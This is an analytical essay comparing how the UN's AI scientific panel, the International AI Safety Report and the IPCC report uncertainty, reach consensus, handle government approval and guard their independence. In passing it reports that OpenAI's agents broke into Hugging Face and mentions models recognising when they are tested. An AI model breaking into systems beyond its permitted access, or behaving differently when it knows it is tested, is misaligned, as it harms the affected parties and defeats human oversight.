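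The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had even less time for its first brief, which it released between three and seven weeks after METR's August report on the incident. It labelled the text an "advance unedited version". The UN often uses this label for documents its editors haven't finished, so it doesn't mean that the experts had failed to check their findings. The press release printed the same long sentence from Qinghua Lu twice, which is a harmless sign of hurry. A mistake about what the agents did, or why, would matter much more, and outside reviewers are most likely to catch it. The Panel could have released the facts in September and taken another month over its broader conclusions about AI training, which depended less on the news.

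The Safety Report team does not seem to have published another Key Update since the February 2026 edition. The Australian government's page on the second update still described it as the second of two when the page was last revised in June (Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025)). The UN Panel's two briefs covered narrower subjects. An official who wants a broad international account of AI capabilities in December 2026 therefore has to use the Panel's July report, whose data stop in May. At the growth rates in the Panel's range, task length would have grown by a factor of 2 to 3.4 since then. The figures that go out of date this quickly would fill only a few pages, and either body could update them every three months and still give outside experts a few weeks to check them.

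## How disagreement and uncertainty are reported

Experts disagree even when they have fresh evidence, and governments need to know how sure the experts are and how much their views differ. The IPCC reports this in calibrated language, a fixed set of terms for confidence and likelihood, each with a stated meaning. Neither AI body has adopted such a scale. Their experts write that something "could" happen or that "some experts" expect it, so readers have to guess how likely it is and how many experts hold that view.

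### The IPCC's grid and scale

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out the IPCC's rules for reporting uncertainty in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. Authors first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate the degree of agreement as low, medium or high. The two ratings place the finding in one of nine boxes in a grid, which shows whether authors should go on to state a level of confidence or a probability.

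| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | If possible | If possible | Yes |
| Medium agreement | No fixed rule | No fixed rule | If possible |
| Low agreement | No | No fixed rule | If possible |

IPCC authors who cannot assign a level of confidence to a finding report only the evidence and agreement behind it, for example "limited evidence, low agreement". Those who can may choose one of five levels, from very low to very high. Confidence describes how sound the authors think a finding is, which is different from a probability. For example, someone can have very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. The IPCC has a separate set of terms for probabilities, which authors should use only when their confidence is high or very high.

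| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". Authors may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. They must also explain in the chapter how they weighed the evidence behind each key finding, so that readers can trace the judgement to the studies.

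Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on one view, become overconfident in it, and stay too close to figures from earlier reports. They suggest that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts. They also encourage authors to report unlikely outcomes that would be very damaging or irreversible, since a government managing risk may care about those most.

The AI bodies could use this system now for some findings, such as how often models recognise that they are being tested. It would help less with the most disputed risk, that people permanently lose control of AI. That risk would probably fall into the category of limited evidence and low agreement, and under the IPCC's rules, such findings get no confidence level or probability.

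### How readers understand the terms

The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues asked people what probability they thought sentences from IPCC reports conveyed. The IPCC uses "very unlikely" to mean a chance of less than 10%, but members of the public put it at 41% on average, according to Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014). People also took phrases describing high probabilities to mean lower probabilities than intended.

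Readers understand probability terms better when the numbers are printed beside them. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* describes a study of about 10,000 people in 24 countries, in which only 27% understood the terms as the IPCC does. Adding the numbers raised the share to 40%, so most people still misunderstood them. In a summary published by the IPCC (2016), Budescu and his colleagues add that the combined format helped readers tell the terms apart and interpret them more consistently across languages. This consistency would be useful to the UN Panel, whose readers work in many languages.

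Two phrases that convey about the same probability can leave different impressions of scientific agreement and evidence. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one, British participants took "unlikely" to mean a chance of about 19% and "a small probability" about 15%, a difference that was not statistically significant. But when they imagined a scientist using these words in a round-table discussion, 53% thought the scientist who said "unlikely" was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 26% for "a small probability". In another experiment, participants thought a forecast of rising temperatures had less support from scientists and weaker evidence behind it when it used the word "unlikely".

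Calling an outcome "unlikely" may lead readers to think that experts disagree or the evidence is poor. The experiments that showed this effect used climate forecasts, so it might be weaker or stronger for AI. It matters more for AI than for most subjects because many of the disputed outcomes are severe and, in most experts' view, improbable. Writing "a 5% chance" or "a small probability" would avoid the effect, though Juanchich and colleagues found in one test that the choice of wording made no difference to how worried people were.

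### What the AI bodies write instead

The British rules for the Safety Report require writers to state clearly where experts agree and to acknowledge "where and why" they do not. In the interim edition, Bengio and his co-authors wrote that some experts thought a slowdown in AI progress was "by far most likely", while others thought extremely rapid progress was "possible or likely". They attributed disagreement about risk to different expectations of how fast AI would improve, what society would do to limit the dangers and how well those steps would work. Officials can use these reasons to identify which assumptions to question, but the phrase "some experts" does not show how many people held a view.

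In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that by 2030 progress could plausibly "slow or plateau", continue at its current rate or "accelerate dramatically". This range covers almost every possibility, and the summary does not indicate which is most probable. Bengio told an audience in India that month that people must accept the uncertainty and "prepare for all plausible scenarios", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). The advice is reasonable, but a ministry with a limited budget cannot prepare equally for every scenario. The 2026 edition goes further than earlier ones by drawing on scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, an American group that studies how well people predict events.

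In the disclaimer to its July report, the UN Panel claims only a "broad consensus", in which no member has to endorse every point. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI used almost the same disclaimer in 2024, including the slip "not unilateral", which the Panel evidently copied. The one notable change is that the Panel replaced "majority consensus", which at least suggests a threshold of one half, with "broad consensus". Nobody outside the Panel knows what counts as "broad", so readers cannot tell whether two members or fifteen objected to a sentence.

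United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) describes the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI as a mechanism for reaching consensus. The Panel describes its own task as documenting both consensus and disagreements. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026), Tucker, Dignum and colleagues argue that the Panel has neglected the disagreements and produced a "smoothed broad consensus". They want it to adopt calibrated language, publish its threshold for consensus and explain what happens to minority positions.

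The complaint is fair for most of the July report, but the economics section is better. The Panel includes forecasts that differ enormously, along with the results of a large survey of economists, AI researchers, policy specialists and experienced forecasters. Most of the disagreement in the survey remained even when respondents assumed the same rate of AI progress, so agreement about AI's capabilities would not resolve the dispute about economic growth.

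The report describes one forecast in two inconsistent ways, which could mislead a finance ministry. In the main text, the median forecast for the United States in 2030 is that AI will add about 1.2% a year to productivity. A footnote describes the same 1.2% as productivity growth, without mentioning AI's share. If the footnote is right, part of that growth would have happened without AI.

### Ten experts and one severe outcome

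Suppose an assessment body asks ten experts for the probability that AI will cause a specific disaster by 2040. Their answers are 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 30% and 50%. The median is 4%, but the mean is 11.7%, nearly three times as high. The highest answer is 500 times the lowest.

| How the body reports the answers | Result | What readers cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 4% | Three experts put the chance at 15% or more |
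| Mean | 11.7% | Seven of the ten gave a lower figure |
| Range | 0.1% to 50% | Where the other eight answers lie |
| IPCC grid | Limited evidence, low agreement | All the numbers |
| Sentence all ten could sign | "This disaster is possible, and experts disagree about how likely it is." | Whether most experts are closer to 0.1% or to 50% |

Whether a report uses the median or the mean can change a decision. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, a safeguard that halves a 4% probability, the median, prevents an expected loss of $20 billion. That would not justify spending $50 billion on the safeguard. The mean of 11.7% would justify it, because the expected loss prevented rises to about $58 billion. The IPCC's term would also change from "very unlikely" at 4% to "unlikely" at 11.7%.

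The mean also depends heavily on one expert, who answered 50%. Without that answer, the mean would fall to 7.4%, while the median would fall only from 4% to 3%. But the median would stay at 4% even if the three experts with the highest estimates all changed their answers to 90%, and a government would probably want to know about such a change.

The sentence that all ten experts could sign is the least informative, because it would be just as true if nine had said 0.1% and one had said 50%, or the other way round. The body could print all ten answers in a single line, with short explanations from the experts who gave the lowest and highest. Readers could then calculate any average they liked, and might learn that the expert who said 50% expects AI to improve much faster than the expert who said 0.1% does.

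### Does consensus understate risk?

A group that publishes only what everyone accepts will tend to drop its members' strongest warnings. Maria Ressa's description of the Panel's findings as "the floor of our concern" implies that the Panel did this. The same rule also removes the strongest reassurances. In the example, the expert who put the chance at 0.1% wanted to tell governments they could safely ignore the disaster, but the other nine would never have agreed. The remaining statements are vague, and readers may find them more or less alarming than most of the experts intended. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% can accept the Panel's warning that poor risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but many readers will imagine a much higher chance.

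The best-known argument that scientists understate risks comes from climate science. Keynyn Brysse and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?*, reviewed comparisons between earlier projections and later outcomes. They found that scientists had underestimated several important effects of warming and that overestimates were less common. They suggested that scientists value restraint and scepticism so highly that they demand more evidence for a dramatic claim than for a less dramatic one. If so, changing a panel's voting rules would not remove the bias, because it begins before the panel meets.

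Sea level was one of the main examples. In 2007 the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. It did not think the available models could support an estimate of any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, so it left that acceleration out of the range, in effect treating it as zero. The IPCC explained the omission, but anyone who saw only the numbers would have taken 59 centimetres for something close to the worst case. In 2013, with better ice models, the IPCC projected a rise of 26 to 82 centimetres for roughly the same period.

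The IPCC has also overstated dangers. One 2007 chapter gave a very high likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 (p. 493), which was physically implausible. The chapter relied on a report from the conservation group WWF, which drew on a magazine article. The IPCC withdrew the claim in 2010. The same volume stated that 55% of the Netherlands lay below sea level, but the correct figure was 26%, with another 29% at risk of river flooding. Both errors came from poor checking of sources more than from how experts reach agreement, so a panel can be too cautious in its main conclusions and still overstate a danger elsewhere in its report.

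Assessments of AI also contain this second kind of mistake. The Panel's sentence on biological weapons is one-sided, and the Safety Report overstates a hacking result in rewording it.

Other critics object more to the Panel's emphasis than to particular errors. Tucker and colleagues find it unclear why the Panel emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk so much more than the harms of existing systems. They note that these priorities match the research interests of some of its best-known members. They also point out that many of its claims about capabilities come from developers or people close to them, although the Panel warns against letting companies assess their own products. Companies can gain from making their models look powerful, so relying on these sources could lead the Panel to exaggerate its findings. The Panel has never given a probability of catastrophe, so the critics cannot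 accuse it of giving one that is too high.

### Earlier statements and what happened

By late 2026 it was possible to check some of what the Safety Report's writers had said about the future in 2024 and 2025.

| Statement | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| May 2024: some experts think a slowdown is by far most likely, and others think extremely rapid progress is possible or likely | Progress sped up. An index combining about 40 tests rose by 15.3 points a year from April 2024, up from 8.1 before |
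| May 2024: AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks "could emerge", though researchers debate how likely they are | Criminals and state-linked groups used AI in hacking. The UN Panel's July report describes no biological attack carried out with AI |
| January 2025: sophisticated agents would be able to complete longer projects on computers, bringing new benefits and risks | Agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face |
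| January 2025: the pace of progress "may remain high or even accelerate" | The length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.6 months, compared with 6.6 months before October 2024 |
| January 2025: if trends continue, some models will use about 100 times more training computation by the end of 2026 than the largest models of 2023 | Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used far less than that. Other developers may have come closer |

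The figures on the pace of progress come from charts in the report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and run to the first half of 2026.

The first four statements hold up well, largely because they would have been hard to get wrong. They were worded with "could" or "may", or listed opposite views. The statement about "some experts" would have been just as accurate if progress had stalled in 2025. Only the forecast about computation had a number and a date, and it looks too high for at least one leading developer. It was also the most useful of the five to learn from, because the error pointed to the contribution of better algorithms.

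Experts who were wrong about AI capabilities in this period mostly underestimated them. Those who thought a slowdown was by far the most likely outcome were mistaken, at least up to the end of 2026. Bengio admitted being surprised by o3's results, and a February 2026 list of things AI could not do was quickly outdated. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI similarly notes that AI achieved gold-medal scores at the 2025 mathematics Olympiad much sooner than many experts had predicted.

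Predictions about harm have a more mixed record. AI did become a serious tool for hackers, but there was no clear sign of the large effects on total employment that some people had feared. A writer can therefore underestimate how quickly AI will improve and overestimate the damage it will do, at least in the short term. Five statements are too few to measure any bias precisely. Nobody can yet check the most serious disagreement, because it is about events that may be decades away or may never happen.

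### Surveys, forecasting panels and minority statements

Assessors could ask more people and publish the answers as numbers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), the largest survey of this kind, questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences. The median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Another group of respondents, asked about the same outcome happening because people could not control AI, gave a median of 10%. The second outcome is included in the first and so cannot be more probable. At least some of these answers therefore reflect the wording of the question more than a settled estimate.

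Structured expert elicitation tries to get more careful answers from fewer people. In one common version, organisers first ask experts questions in their field whose answers the organisers already know. They give more weight to experts whose stated ranges are narrow and reliably contain the right answer, then ask the questions they need answered. Jonathan Bamber and colleagues did this with 22 ice-sheet experts in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019). For a world about 5°C warmer, the experts' combined 90% range for 2100 included a rise of more than two metres. Two years later, the IPCC wrote that it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres under very high emissions, and labelled this low confidence. Coastal planners could then see a possible outcome that the IPCC's 2007 range had left out.

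The method would work for many questions about AI. Organisers could ask experts to predict how soon models will pass a new benchmark, and know within months who was right. The method would be harder to apply to catastrophes, because there are no past cases to test experts on, and someone who predicts benchmark scores well may be no better than others at predicting whether people will lose control of AI.

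Forecasting tournaments also let participants debate their estimates and provide a record of their accuracy. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports a tournament held over several months in 2022 with subject experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on shorter-term questions. The AI experts' median estimate that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Debate hardly brought the two groups closer. The superforecasters' better record doesn't necessarily make them more reliable on AI. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the mathematics Olympiad by 2025, while the AI experts gave it 8.6%, and both estimates were far too low.

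Some researchers would rather not have probability estimates of AI risk at all. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who have both contributed to the Safety Report, argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that forecasters have neither similar past events nor a good theory to work from. A figure like 3% can therefore make a guess seem more reliable than it is. This is a strong argument against basing a law on the median of a survey, but a weaker one against publishing the full range of answers, since an official who sees answers from 0.1% to 50% is unlikely to mistake them for a measurement. Writers who avoid numbers still have to choose between phrases like "may" and "could well", and readers will assign their own rough probability to either.

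Minority statements explain why someone disagrees, which numbers cannot do. In its 2025 proposal for the UN Panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggested including notes of dissenting opinions, but the General Assembly's resolution does not mention them. The UK government's rules for the Safety Report provide for printing objections only from members of the Expert Advisory Panel, not from senior advisers such as Narayanan or the report's writers.

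Dissents can also mislead. A journalist may present one objector and 39 supporters as two equal camps, and a member with ties to a company or a government could use a dissent to cast doubt on an inconvenient finding. The UN Panel could limit both problems by printing how many members support each statement and requiring those members to cite evidence. It could also ask all 40 members for anonymous estimates on a few important questions before they begin drafting, and publish all the answers. Anonymity would matter to members whose governments or employers might dislike their views.

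## Who controls the final text

The experts in both AI bodies decide the final wording of their reports, whereas governments must agree on every line of an IPCC summary before it is published.

### How governments approve an IPCC summary

The IPCC has three levels of endorsement. Governments "approve" a Summary for Policymakers line by line, "adopt" certain longer texts section by section, and "accept" a full report as a whole. Acceptance means governments find the report comprehensive, objective and balanced, although they have not discussed each line. The cover must describe the full report as accepted "but not approved in detail".

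De Pryck and Hulme (2022), in *Governmental Approval*, draw on eight years of observing IPCC meetings. Their account and the rules give the following sequence:

1. The co-chairs of a working group draft the summary while the authors are still writing the chapters. Experts and governments review it together with the second draft of the report.
2. Governments send written comments on the final draft. By then the authors know which sentences are likely to cause trouble and have checked that they can defend them.
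3. Delegates and authors meet, usually for a week. Delegates propose changes to each sentence, and the authors, sitting on a podium, respond and suggest wording that fits the evidence.
4. If delegates get stuck, the chair sends the sentence to a "huddle" at the back of the room or to a "contact group". Two delegates run each contact group, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.
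5. When nobody asks to speak, the sentence stands. If no wording satisfies everyone, governments can record the differing views or delete the passage.
6. Governments accept the full report. After that the authors may change the chapters only to fix small editorial errors or to match the summary, and they must list the matching changes in writing.

IPCC authors have no formal veto over the summary, though under the rules governments should consult them on whether it matches the full report. In practice, governments can hardly change a sentence without the authors' consent, because the IPCC would face severe criticism. The authors can also threaten to leave. They made that threat when governments came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice from the fifth Synthesis Report, and the delegates suddenly became more cooperative.

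In Associated Press' *UN climate report balances science and politics* (2014), Chris Field, who co-chaired another IPCC working group, said that scientists have a two-way valve and can move findings into or out of the summary, while governments have a one-way valve and can only take them out. This slightly oversimplifies the process, because governments also propose additions, though these need the authors' agreement. Authors can therefore keep false statements out of the summary, but they can't stop governments from removing accurate findings.

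### What governments cut in 2014

In April 2014, delegates from 107 countries met in Berlin to approve the summary of the IPCC's report on mitigation, or ways to limit climate change. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) describes the arguments almost sentence by sentence.

Some of the bargaining improved the text. The draft attributed about 75% of the growth in annual emissions between 2000 and 2010 to energy supply and industry. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Egypt objected to the focus on those two sectors. An informal group then wrote a sentence with separate figures for energy supply (47%), industry (30%), transport (11%) and buildings (3%). This gave readers more detail and still showed that energy supply and industry together accounted for 77% of the growth.

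Another draft sentence stated with high confidence that more than half of all carbon dioxide emissions since 1750 had occurred in the last 40 years, about 1,100 billion of 2,000 billion tonnes. China questioned the high confidence because some of the underlying data were very uncertain. The approved sentence uses "about half", keeps the high confidence and omits the tonnes.

The longest dispute was about how to group countries. The authors wanted to show emissions for the World Bank's four income groups. *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics* (Pidcock, 2014) reports that the data showed industrialised countries' emissions starting to flatten while those of upper-middle-income countries grew rapidly. Governments were then negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and both kinds of country could expect others to use the figures against them.

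A contact group argued about this for three days. The authors said that income explained emissions better than any other indicator they had assessed. Several developing countries replied that grouping countries by their income at one date biased the results, and that income did not "capture history". On the last day, the authors offered to keep roughly the same groups but remove the word "income" everywhere except in a footnote on methods. That failed too, and delegates agreed to delete four figures, including one that grouped countries by region. They could not agree on wording for the related text, so they cut it as well. Some governments wanted at least to keep the references to the chapters that contained the data, but these were also deleted after China, India, Saudi Arabia and others objected.

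The objectors reasonably criticized the categories, since any grouping makes some countries look better and others worse. But that does not justify removing the references, which would only have told readers where to find the data. The figures would also have helped the poorest countries by showing how little they emitted.

Governments made deeper cuts to the section on international cooperation. Its lead author, the Harvard economist Robert Stavins, published his letter of complaint to the working group's co-chairs. Stavins (2014) recounts in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* that a contact group began work at about 11 p.m. on the last Friday, with two hours to find acceptable wording, and deleted almost 75% of the text. One or two countries could get a sentence removed, because a single objection can halt the whole approval. Several delegates also negotiated for their countries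 in the UN climate talks, so they were judging research on agreements they had a direct interest in. Stavins thought this put them in an impossible position and blamed the procedure rather than the people.

The three co-chairs replied in the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2 (International Cooperation)* (2014). They acknowledged that the deletions were made because governments were unlikely to approve all the findings. But they pointed out that the authors had also agreed to the approved text, which the co-chairs considered scientifically credible. One co-chair, Ottmar Edenhofer, later rejected the suggestion that the text had become a summary "by policymakers", according to PIK's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014).

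Other authors were divided over approval. Pidcock quotes David Victor, who had worked on the subject of the deleted figures, as saying that a few countries could block findings that many scientists had spent years reviewing. Navroz Dubash and two other lead authors considered approval "worth preserving" because it distinguished the IPCC's work from many other technical reports.

Stavins and the co-chairs hardly disagreed about what had happened, but Stavins objected to the omissions while the co-chairs defended the remaining text. Both can be right, because a summary can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is accurate. Everyone agreed that the chapters and the authors' Technical Summary were unchanged. But a minister who read only the approved summary would not have learned which group of countries had the fastest-growing emissions.

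### The dispute over the next reports

Governments also have to agree on the IPCC's timetable, and a few of them can delay it. October's meeting in Addis Ababa was the sixth in a row to end without dates for the three main volumes, according to Carbon Brief. The current cycle began in July 2023. A table in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* shows that governments took between seven months and just under two years to agree on a timetable in earlier cycles.

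Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three volumes of the IPCC report in 2028, in time for the global stocktake. *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) lists Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya among those resisting. They argue that a longer schedule would allow more countries to take part. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin recorded that, at an earlier meeting, some governments wanted more time to review the reports before approving them, so the approval step is one of the reasons for delay. Kari De Pryck told Carbon Brief that there was clearly obstruction, but that some of the concerns about inclusion were legitimate.

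A consensus rule favours those who are willing to wait. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had warned that governments would have to decide before the end of 2026 for everything to be published by the end of 2028. On 4 December they postponed that decision until March. If Skea was right, the countries that wanted a slower schedule have probably got one without having to persuade anybody. The authors have continued drafting, though Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the physical science group, described the conditions as "very difficult".

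### What the AI texts commit governments to

The 2026 Safety Report says its writing team jointly had "full discretion" over the content, under the chair's leadership. Bengio, the chair, has "ultimate responsibility" for it. Under the British rules he could overrule all of his writers, and the governments' nominees only advise him. According to the disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any government. Such disclaimers are common in collective works, but they mean that no particular person has to defend a given sentence as their own opinion.

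The British government owns the copyright and lets anyone reuse the text under an open licence, but its ownership gives it no right to change the findings.

The members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI have similar freedom over what they write. The Panel takes responsibility for the content and publication of its July report, though the UN holds the copyright. The Panel states that the report does not represent the views of the United Nations and that nothing in it should be read as a government's official position.

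| Text | What governments may do | Who settles the wording |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC Summary for Policymakers | Comment in writing, then approve every line | Governments, with the authors' agreement |
| IPCC chapters | Comment in writing, then accept the whole | The authors |
| IPCC Technical Paper | Comment in writing, twice | The authors, in consultation with the IPCC's elected bureau |
| Safety Report | Comment through their nominees | The chair |
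| UN Panel's annual report | Give their views at meetings, with no right to amend | The Panel's members |

None of these texts is legally binding, not even an approved IPCC summary. But in practice, according to De Pryck and Hulme, governments generally expect one another not to dispute approved findings in later negotiations. By contrast, a delegate at the Global Dialogue can dismiss a UN Panel finding they dislike as the opinion of its 40 members.

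### Is approval worth the cost?

Line-by-line approval makes governments read the text. A delegation that may have to defend its position on any sentence needs to consult its own experts first, and some of them will find mistakes or unclear passages. Approval also forces a government to be specific about its objections. The United States could decline to back the 2026 Safety Report without identifying any sentence it thought was wrong, which it could not easily have done in an approval session.

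But approval binds governments only loosely. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming, then had a statement added to the meeting's record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At the climate conference that followed, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a decision to "welcome" the report. Approval made it more awkward to disown the science but did not prevent it. Approval may have more influence in court, where campaigners have used approved summaries as evidence in climate cases.

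Government approval itself adds less delay than the IPCC's long cycles suggest. IPCC rules require a draft Synthesis Report to reach governments eight weeks before the approval session, which takes about a week. If an AI body copied this, its evidence would be about two months older at publication. That delay would be acceptable for an annual report but too long for a brief on a recent incident.

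This assumes that governments finish on time. The session that approved the last Synthesis Report, in March 2023, ended 49 hours late, and IISD noted concerns about a "lack of inclusivity". A large delegation can work in shifts when a meeting runs through the night, but a delegate who came alone has to miss part of it to sleep or go home.

With AI, diluted findings would be a bigger problem than delayed ones. American delegates might want to remove figures on their country's share of the world's computing power, and Chinese delegates might object to passages on surveillance or on open-weight models with weak safeguards. Two governments voted against the Panel's members, who took office anyway, but under a consensus rule either government could have blocked a summary. Authors who know a government's "red lines" may also leave a finding out of the draft, and readers would not know it was missing.

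Governments would probably find it easier to approve the text now than later. Delegates in Berlin were protecting their positions in talks on a new climate agreement, and no comparable negotiation on AI exists yet. If one begins, governments will have more reason to fight over the wording, just when a shared account of the facts would help them most. For now, though, the AI bodies seem right to leave the text to the experts. Requiring approval would make the reports less frank and somewhat slower to produce, and governments could still back out of their commitment to the findings.

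### Designs in between

Governments could approve an assessment's questions but not its answers. The IPCC already works partly this way, since governments approve each report's outline and the questions that the Synthesis Report addresses. The yearly report on AI risks that Pouget and colleagues proposed in 2024 could have worked the same way. However, De Pryck and Hulme found that governments dispute outlines too. Oil-producing countries have opposed the term "fossil fuel" at that stage. Governments could therefore still keep an unwanted answer out of a report by removing the question.

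A safer version would let governments add questions but not remove any. Each of the UN's five regional groups might choose two questions a year. The UN Panel would answer those ten, and its members would decide what else to cover. Governments would then have a reason to read the report, and no government could keep an awkward subject out of it.

The IPCC's Technical Papers, short documents based on its existing reports, offer another model. Governments and experts have at least four weeks to comment on a draft, the authors revise it, and governments have at least four more weeks to comment. The authors then finish the paper in consultation with the bureau, which may have them put any remaining differences in a footnote. Governments do not vote on the paper. The Safety Report's procedure is already similar, except that the IPCC also publishes the comments and the authors' replies.

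Stavins wanted the IPCC to stop requiring governments to approve text on international cooperation unanimously. More broadly, he urged it to publicise documents that governments had commented on but not approved, such as the Technical Summary, instead of the Summary for Policymakers. Readers could then compare the authors' summary with the governments' version and see what was missing. Other researchers proposed moving the most political questions into a separate process. This would protect the answers from government influence, but those answers would lose the shared ownership that approval is meant to create.

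Footnotes could be more useful if they named the countries that objected. IPCC delegates are reluctant to be named in a summary and usually ask for their reservations to go into the minutes, which few people read. An AI body could print each reservation beside the disputed finding, with the country's name and its scientific reason. A powerful government might use this to cast doubt on a sound result, but it would have to give a reason that other experts could check. The UN Panel could try this with its 2027 report by sending governments a draft four weeks before it finishes the text.

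## Independence from governments, companies and the UN

Governments and companies cannot dictate any of the text in either AI report, but they can influence the work earlier by funding it, supplying staff, or choosing or employing the experts.

### Who pays

Britain commissioned the Safety Report and pays the nine secretariat members who work at its AI Security Institute. The first full edition is number DSIT 2025/001 in the research series of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the 2026 edition lists an enquiries address at the same department. In the opening pages of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues name dozens of reviewers but give no funders or budget, so readers cannot tell who pays the five secretariat members at Mila, which Bengio founded.

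There seems to be no evidence that Britain changed a finding, and the chair's final say would make that difficult. But Britain does have an interest in the subject, because the Safety Report has to judge how well tests of AI models work and Britain's institute is one of the leading testers. In his foreword to the 2026 edition, the British minister Kanishka Narayan names the institute among those that "drive innovative AI research forward". Britain could also stop funding the report, so a team that hopes to write a third edition has some reason not to embarrass it.

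The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has several donors but no budget of its own. In its resolution, the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support the Panel "within existing resources" and encouraged governments, companies, banks and foundations to contribute. An AI company could therefore pay for part of the Panel's work, as long as the contribution was made public. The Panel's July report lists no AI company among its donors. The secretariat thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, and writes that the Panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without them. The fund is part of the philanthropy of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar.

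Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, object that the list gives no amounts or conditions and does not separate money from help in kind. They say this is not evidence that donors control the Panel. But they find it awkward that three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth support a body that warns about the concentration of AI power. (Their publisher, Tech Policy Press, discloses that it has received Omidyar money too.)

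The size of a government's contribution matters because lending a meeting room gives it much less influence than covering half the costs. Spain offered to host the Panel's first in-person meeting, which took place in Madrid in April. Two months later, according to the United Nations transcript of the General Assembly briefing, Bengio asked governments to keep funding such meetings, although the Panel may have to assess those governments' AI policies.

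Tucker and colleagues suggest pooling the contributions, so that nobody can connect one government's money with a particular report. The UN's regular budget would spread the cost over all 193 members, but the United States, the largest contributor to that budget, opposes the Panel.

### Who runs the secretariats

The UN Panel's July report lists 21 people in its secretariat. Nine of them, including the coordinator, Amandeep Singh Gill, work for the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The negotiator Tony Oweke writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that governments did not want that office to have the job. UN agencies compete for donors' money and for control of AI policy, and Oweke says some interpret the rules to suit themselves. Governments preferred to draw on an existing group of UN agencies and limit the UN's role to administration and logistics.

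Governments expressed that preference only loosely in the resolution, which asks the Secretary-General for "appropriate Secretariat support" that uses capacities from across the UN. This left him free to let the technology office coordinate. Governments still got part of what they wanted, since another nine of the 21 are rapporteurs from other parts of the UN, such as UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union.

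The remaining three help with editing and drafting. They work for the United Nations University and answer to it on administrative matters, but answer to the Panel on the content and language of its texts. This is a sensible protection, because whoever writes a first draft can strongly shape the final one. The UN's *FAQ* on the Panel adds that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the UN does not review the findings. It also says that the secretariat may provide "other substantive support" at the Panel's request, which goes further than the role Oweke describes.

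Tucker and colleagues want a clear barrier between the Panel's science and the technology office, because the office has its own policy aims. The office's staff also handle the Panel's fundraising and publicity. The Safety Report also lacks such a barrier. Everyone in its secretariat works for either the government that commissioned the report or the institute that the report's chair founded, and the secretariat advises him on whom to appoint.

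### Who chooses the experts, and who else employs them

Britain appointed Bengio, who appoints the Safety Report's writers. The UN Panel could have had a more independent selection process. According to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, an early draft provided for an Independent Appointment Committee, but negotiators replaced it with a list from the Secretary-General. More than 2,600 people applied for the 40 seats. The UN has published the criteria, but its *FAQ* does not say who assessed the applications.

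Panel members have the legal status of UN "experts on mission". Each has promised not to seek or accept instructions about the Panel's work from any government or other source, including an employer. Employers could still influence members without instructing them, because people usually know which findings their employer would dislike.

Four members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. United Nations' *Panel Members* page gives their posts:

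- Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Ethiopia leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya.
- Joëlle Barral of France leads research on AI and healthcare at Google DeepMind.
- Maximilian Nickel of Germany is a research director at Meta.
- Silvio Savarese of Italy is chief scientist at Salesforce and a professor at Stanford.

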